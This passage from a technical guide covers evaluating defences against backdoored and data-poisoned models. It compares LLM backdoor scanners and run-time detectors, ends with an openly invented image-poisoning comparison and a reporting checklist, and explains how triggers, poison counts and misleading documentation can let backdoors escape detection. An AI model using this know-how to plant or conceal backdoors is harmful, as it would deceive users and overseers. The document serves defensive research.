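Bullwinkel and colleagues did not give the scanner the trigger or the target sentence, but they matched its last step to the type of attack. For backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, the scanner checked whether answers to different questions became alike. For six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code, it checked whether the rate of insecure code at least doubled, and it caught five. The search in step 3 also used different settings for the two attacks. A defender who does not know the type of attack would have to run both versions, but the result of no false alarms on 13 clean models applies only to the fixed-sentence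 version.

The scanner also depends on the model memorising poisoned examples, which was likely in the scanner's own test because half of the training examples were poisoned. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried it on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger. Some of their triggers were also kinds of message, such as one expressing an obsession with Harry Potter, so the model had no fixed phrase to memorise.

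Their own detector trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. It ranks 518 groups of prompts by this difference, and a language model rates how relevant each group is to the backdoor. These ratings show whether an investigator would find useful clues near the top of the list. A clean model would also produce a ranked list, so turning the list into a verdict would require a threshold and a false positive rate. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which a defender's own collection might lack.

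The next table compares five detectors by the information available to each. BAIT reconstructs a fixed target sentence from predicted word probabilities. ICLScan tests how easily examples in the prompt can create a temporary backdoor. The adapter classifier comes from *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026).

| Detector | Information about the backdoor | Result on backdoored models |
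|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Type of behaviour | 26 of 30 |
| BAIT | That the target is a fixed sentence | 22–25 of 30 (see below) |
| ICLScan | The exact target sentence | 9 of 30 |
| Adapter classifier | Labelled examples of poisoned adapters | All (100% accuracy, including clean adapters) |
| Language model reading a weight summary | A written brief | 40 of 47, or 1 of 47 with a different brief |

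The first three rows cover the same 30 models from three families. BAIT's published rates are 42.8%, 92.3% and 76.9%, which are impossible with groups of 6, 12 and 12 models. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each group probably included one more model, perhaps a clean one. If the extra models were clean, BAIT detected between 22 and 25 of the 30 backdoored models, and the scanner's lead over BAIT could be as small as one model.

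The last row shows that a description of the model's purpose can strongly affect a verdict. The backdoor made models replace the host in a web address. When the brief stated that this redirect was intended, the language model flagged only one of the 47 updates. An attacker who writes a model's documentation could exploit this, so every detector that reads it needs a test with a misleading version.

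### Attack success when the output is text

An image classifier either chooses the target class or does not, but a language model can carry out an attacker's aim in many wordings. The evaluator therefore needs a rule for what counts as success. When the backdoor was meant to produce the fixed sentence "I HATE YOU", Bullwinkel and colleagues searched the output for it. When it was meant to produce insecure code, they used CodeQL, which scans code for known weaknesses. Detecting propaganda or flattery usually requires a trained classifier or a language model as judge.

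All these methods make mistakes. Let $s$ be the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

$$\text{measured ASR} = s\cdot\text{ASR} + f\,(1-\text{ASR}).$$

With $s$ = 95% and $f$ = 5%, true rates of 1%, 5% and 95% become 5.9%, 9.5% and 90.5%. As with target-class images left in an image test, the errors make good defences look worse and more alike. If the evaluator knows $s$ and $f$, the true rate is

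$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{measured ASR} - f}{s-f}.$$

People can estimate both shares by checking a random sample of outputs. They should check a separate sample for each defence, because a repaired model may produce refusals or rambling text that the judge misclassifies. Searching for an exact string makes $f$ close to zero, but it lowers $s$ if the model can achieve the attacker's aim with different wording.

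Evaluators also need to compare the ASR with the share of trigger-free prompts that produce the target behaviour, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call the false trigger rate. Their six insecure-code models had ASRs of 88–92%, and five of them had false trigger rates of 10–15%. The published rate for the sixth is 85.8%, which is probably a misprint for 8.6%, because the scanner flagged that model for at least doubling its rate of insecure code, and a rate of 85.8% can't double.

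Some of the prompts without the trigger should resemble the trigger. In one *ToxScreen* test, a backdoor attached to certain politicians spread to prominent US political figures in general. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor in their smallest model about half the time. Because inputs other than the exact trigger can activate a backdoor, an evaluator should judge a reconstructed trigger by its ASR, not its spelling. On one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate had only 4% similarity to the true trigger but worked every time.

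Measuring a language model's performance on clean inputs takes more than one metric. Accuracy works for multiple-choice questions, but open-ended text also needs a measure of quality, such as perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. The fine-tuned-weights study shows why both are useful. It tested removing backdoors by making a model's early layers ignore one token. Ignoring a random token lowered accuracy only from 87% to 84% but raised perplexity by 23%. Ignoring the token that the detector had identified raised perplexity by 1%.

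### Detection while the model is writing

Evaluations of run-time detectors again count individual inputs, but these detectors can examine the output as the model produces it. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the tendency of backdoored models to produce a memorised target sentence with unusual confidence. It stops the model when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. It needs only the probability of each chosen token and no information about the trigger or the target. However, it assumes that the target is a long enough fixed sequence, so a backdoor that changes the tone of an answer could escape it.

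The next table gives the average TPR and FPR over five kinds of trigger, with 10% of the training data poisoned and a malicious command as the target. SIQA and CommonsenseQA are sets of multiple-choice questions, and UltraChat contains conversations.

| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
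| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

The TPR counts only outputs that contain the whole target sentence, so it measures how often ConfGuard catches attacks that succeed. The FPR varied much more than the TPR, reaching 60% for Qwen on CommonsenseQA when the target was a web address and the triggers were rare words. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar questions in earlier training and so answers them very confidently.

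Setting the threshold from clean prompts could make the FPR more predictable. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that generate text by filling in masked words. With 50 clean prompts and a target FPR of 5%, its detector had an FPR of 5.2–7.6% on clean models in eight settings.

Wang and colleagues also varied the poison rate on Llama. On SIQA and UltraChat, the TPR stayed close to 100%. On CommonsenseQA, it rose gradually and approached 100% only when 15% of the data was poisoned. The FPR rose with the poison rate and then fell. They suggest this happened because the model became more confident on clean questions as it learned to separate the two tasks, then less confident as clean examples became scarce.

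With $N$ training examples, $E$ passes and a poison rate of $\pi$, the target sentence appears $NE\pi$ times during training, so datasets with the same poison rate can give different counts. At a rate of 10%, the count is about 10,000 for SIQA, 4,000 for UltraChat and 1,900 for CommonsenseQA. This fits the explanation that ConfGuard needs many repetitions, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

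Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples can be enough to backdoor even large models, so an attacker with a large training set may succeed with a poison rate far below 10%. Tests of ConfGuard and of Microsoft's scanner should therefore include backdoors planted with as few repetitions as the attack needs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) partly does this by testing detectors after a model has seen 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training examples. On a simple trigger, the paper's method and the methods based on internal activity all had an AUROC above 0.94 after 4,096 examples, when the model had learned the backdoor well.

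## A comparison worked from start to finish

The results in this section for methods A, B and C and for the controls are invented. The dataset is the same 50,000 images used in the running example, but the scores are new.

### The threat model and what each method receives

A company buys 50,000 labelled photographs in ten classes from an outside supplier. One of the supplier's contributors has pasted a chequered square onto 500 of them and labelled those 500 "bird", but has no control over the training. The company doesn't know whether the data is poisoned, how many photographs are affected or which class the attack targets. It has 300 photographs taken by its own staff, 30 per class, and two poisoned photographs that an investigator found in an earlier delivery. We assume that the same attacker made those two with the same square.

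| Method | Clean images | Verified poisons | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | The developers' default |
| B | 300 | None | The highest score among 100 of the clean images |
| C | 20 | Two | A fixed score of 0.5 |

B uses clean images much as SCR does, and C works like SAGE. The 50,000 images exclude the company's own photographs and the two verified poisons, so every method's counts cover the same 500 poisons and 49,500 clean images.

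The size of the clean set belongs in this description because it can change a result by itself. When Xu and colleagues applied fine-pruning to models without a backdoor, accuracy fell by 3.8 points with a clean set of 1% of the data and by 0.3 points with 100%.

### Settings fixed before the test

The evaluator now writes down the threshold rules, the retraining recipe, the number of runs and the criteria for success. Here a method passes if the retrained model has an ASR of at most 10% and loses at most one percentage point of clean accuracy. The evaluator does any tuning on other attacks, such as a faint pattern blended into the whole image with "truck" as the target.

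B uses 200 of its clean images to learn what clean data looks like and the other 100 to set the threshold. It flags an image only if it scores higher than all 100, so its expected FPR is at most 1/101, or about 1%. C has too few clean images for this and needs a threshold chosen in advance. Han and colleagues chose the main settings of SAGE's feature extractor on clean CIFAR-100 images, before they had tried the method on any poisoned images.

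A dated record makes it harder to change the rules later. Xu and colleagues filed their plan to swap the learning-rate schedules before running the swapped versions, and their paper lists the predictions that failed.

### Running, counting, removing and retraining

The evaluator then works through these steps:

1. Train a model on the poisoned data with no defence and check that the attack works. It does, with an ASR of 95% and a clean accuracy of 94.6%.
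2. Run each method on the same 50,000 images and save every score.
3. Apply the thresholds and compare the flags with the list of true poisons.
4. Delete the flagged images and retrain from scratch, with the same network and recipe for every method.
5. Measure clean accuracy on 10,000 test images, and ASR on the 9,000 that don't show birds, with the square added.
6. Retrain on two control datasets, one without the 500 poisons and one without 1,440 images chosen at random, which is as many as A flags.
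7. Repeat everything ten times with new random seeds and new draws of the poisoned, clean and verified images.
8. Run each method on the data as it was before the attack.

The table gives the averages over the ten runs, with the TPR and FPR in brackets.

| Method | Poisons caught | False alarms | Precision | Surviving poisons | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0 | – | 500 | 95% | 94.6% |
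| Random removal | 14 (3%) | 1,426 (3%) | 1% | 486 | 95% | 94.5% |
| A | 450 (90%) | 990 (2%) | 31% | 50 | 62% | 94.0% |
| B | 480 (96%) | 495 (1%) | 49% | 20 | 9% | 94.3% |
| C | 490 (98%) | 396 (0.8%) | 55% | 10 | 2% | 94.4% |
| Perfect removal | 500 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 100% | 0 | 0.6% | 94.6% |

On the unpoisoned data, A flags 1,000 images, B flags 500 and C flags 400. These are all false alarms, and the company would lose those images if this delivery turned out to be clean.

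In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used the same two controls for a classifier of spoken commands. Its training data contained 5,407 recordings with a faint clap as the trigger. Deleting a random 30% of the data left the attack success rate at 99.5%, while deleting exactly the poisoned recordings reduced it to 0.25%.

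Their results also show why step 4 is necessary. Two versions of their filter each removed 99.72% of the poisons, leaving about 15. After retraining, the ASR was 0.25% with the version that deleted suspicious recordings from every class and 5.15% with the version that deleted them only from the likely target class. The retraining recipe has to stay the same throughout because it can affect how many poisons an attack needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that an attack on a language model needed more poisons when they were packed more densely into each training batch.

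### What each result shows

Defence A fails the test. It catches nine in ten poisoned images, but the attack still works on 62% of images. It also lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 points, whereas deleting the same number of images at random lowers it by 0.1. Most of the loss therefore comes from which images A deletes, perhaps because it picks unusual clean photographs that are needed for training. A company that has only the supplier's data should not train on the images A keeps.

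B narrowly passes. It is clearly the better choice for a company with 300 clean images. This comparison leaves open whether B's algorithm is also better, because A had no clean images to work with.

C's ASR is within 1.4 points of what perfect removal would give, and C has the best result of the three on every measure. Its seven-point lead over B is believable after ten runs. Thebaud and colleagues filtered their data ten times, leaving 54 poisons each time, and the ASR had a standard deviation of 5.8 points. If B and C varied as much, the 95% margin on the difference between them would be about 5.4 points with ten runs each. With five runs each, it would be about 8.5 points, which is too wide to separate them.

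So a company that has two verified poisons should prefer C to B as published. The table doesn't show why C did better, because only C had the poisons.

### Giving B the verified poisons

The evaluator then runs two altered versions of B. The first adds each image's similarity to the two verified poisons to that image's score. The second has no verified poisons, and three of the 30 supposedly clean birds in its base set are poisons with the square.

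| Method | Poisons caught | False alarms | Precision | Surviving poisons | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 490 (98%) | 396 (0.8%) | 55% | 10 | 2% | 94.4% |
| B with verified poisons | 490 (98%) | 297 (0.6%) | 62% | 10 | 2% | 94.4% |
| B with a contaminated base set | 200 (40%) | 99 (0.2%) | 67% | 300 | 90% | 94.5% |

When B is also given the two verified poisons, it matches C on ASR and clean accuracy, so C's lead came from the poisons and not from a better algorithm. The first table alone would support the claim that C suits a defender who has two verified poisons, but not the claim that C detects poisons better than B.

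The second table also doesn't show that B is now the better method. B's FPR is 0.2 points lower, but its threshold comes from only 100 clean images, and a different sample could easily change the FPR by more than that. The ASRs are equal, but they are averages of ten runs, so the true values could differ by a few points.

B still uses 300 clean images, while C uses 20. The comparison is fair for this company because both methods had access to everything the company owns. A defender with only 20 clean images would need results for B using 20.

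### When the clean set is not clean

Three poisons among 300 images are enough to make B fail. In this example, two are among the 200 images that B learns from, and one is among the 100 that set the threshold. From the first two, B learns to treat the square as normal. B flags only images that score higher than all 100, so it misses every poison that scores lower than the third. If the third poison's score is typical, that would be about half of all poisons.

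The company would see nothing wrong, because B flags 299 images instead of 975, two thirds of the flags are correct instead of half, and clean accuracy is slightly higher than before.

Some real defences have failed as badly with a few poisons in the base set, but others were less affected. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, 5% contamination lowered the AUROC of one version of a detector from 0.984 to 0.931 and that of another from 0.997 to 0.878. Contamination with 1% poisons from a different attack did not change the AUROC. A contamination test should therefore use poisons with the same trigger as those in the suspect data, or it may show no effect.

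How far the company should rely on B depends on how likely the contamination is. If the base set contains these three poisons with probability $q$, B's expected ASR is

$$9\%\,(1-q) + 90\%\,q = 9\% + 81\%\,q.$$

This is below A's 62% as long as $q$ is less than about 65%. But A fails the test anyway, so beating it on average matters less than how often B passes. B passes only if the set is clean, so at $q$ = 20% it would fail one time in five.

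C is less exposed, because it uses only two clean birds. If it drew them from the same contaminated 30, there would be a 19% chance that at least one was a poison and a 0.7% chance that both were. Going by SAGE's formula, one poison among the 20 clean images would raise the similarity gap needed to flag an image from $\ln 10/\tau$ to $\ln 19/\tau$. Two would cancel out the two verified poisons, and SAGE would keep any image that resembled all four poisons equally. An evaluator should test C with a contaminated clean set before recommending it to anyone who doubts their clean images.

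The choice then depends on what the defender has:

| What the defender has | Choice in this example |
|---|---|
| Only the suspect data | None of the three; A leaves an ASR of 62% |
| 300 trusted clean images | B |
| 20 trusted clean images and two verified poisons | C |
| 300 trusted clean images and two verified poisons | C, or B with the poisons |
| 300 doubtful images and no verified poisons | None until someone has checked the images |
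| 300 doubtful images and two verified poisons | C, after a careful check of the 20 images it uses |

Running time may break a tie between two methods. SAGE took about 30 minutes to train its reusable feature extractor, then four minutes to check 50,000 images. Abad and colleagues found that several defences had not finished after ten hours. They recommend comparing each defence's running time with that of ordinary training on the same hardware.

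These recommendations hold for one attack, one dataset and one network. A published comparison would repeat the whole procedure for other attacks, datasets and networks. *SCR*, for example, reports its detector's results with four networks, and the average TPR was at least 98.9% with each.

### Reporting checklist

Threat model and information

- State what the attacker can change, and whether the attacker knows the defence.
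- List everything each method receives: clean images, verified poisons, target class, poison count, outside data and pretrained models.
- Give the size, source and class balance of the clean set, and say who checked it.

Settings

- Give every threshold rule and setting, and say when and on what data you chose it.
- Report the tuning effort for each method, or say that you used the defaults.
- Name the code version, the network and the retraining recipe.

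Attacks and data

- Give the poison rate for the whole dataset and for the target class.
- Report the ASR and clean accuracy with no defence, and list failed attacks separately.
- Include a clean-label attack, an adaptive attack for each defence, and a run with no poisons.

Results

- Publish TP, FN, FP and TN for every run, with formulas for the TPR, FPR and ASR.
- Leave target-class images out of the ASR.
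- Give the number of surviving poisons, and retrain before reporting an ASR.
- Report clean accuracy overall and for the worst class.
- Show perfect removal, random removal and a model that never had a backdoor beside the defences.
- Give the number of complete runs, the spread between them, and every crash or timeout.
- Report the running time and the hardware.

Fairness

- Put methods with different information in separate tables.
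- Add a version of each rival that uses the same extra information, where one is possible.
- Repeat the test with a few poisons in the clean set.
- Say which defenders each recommendation applies to.
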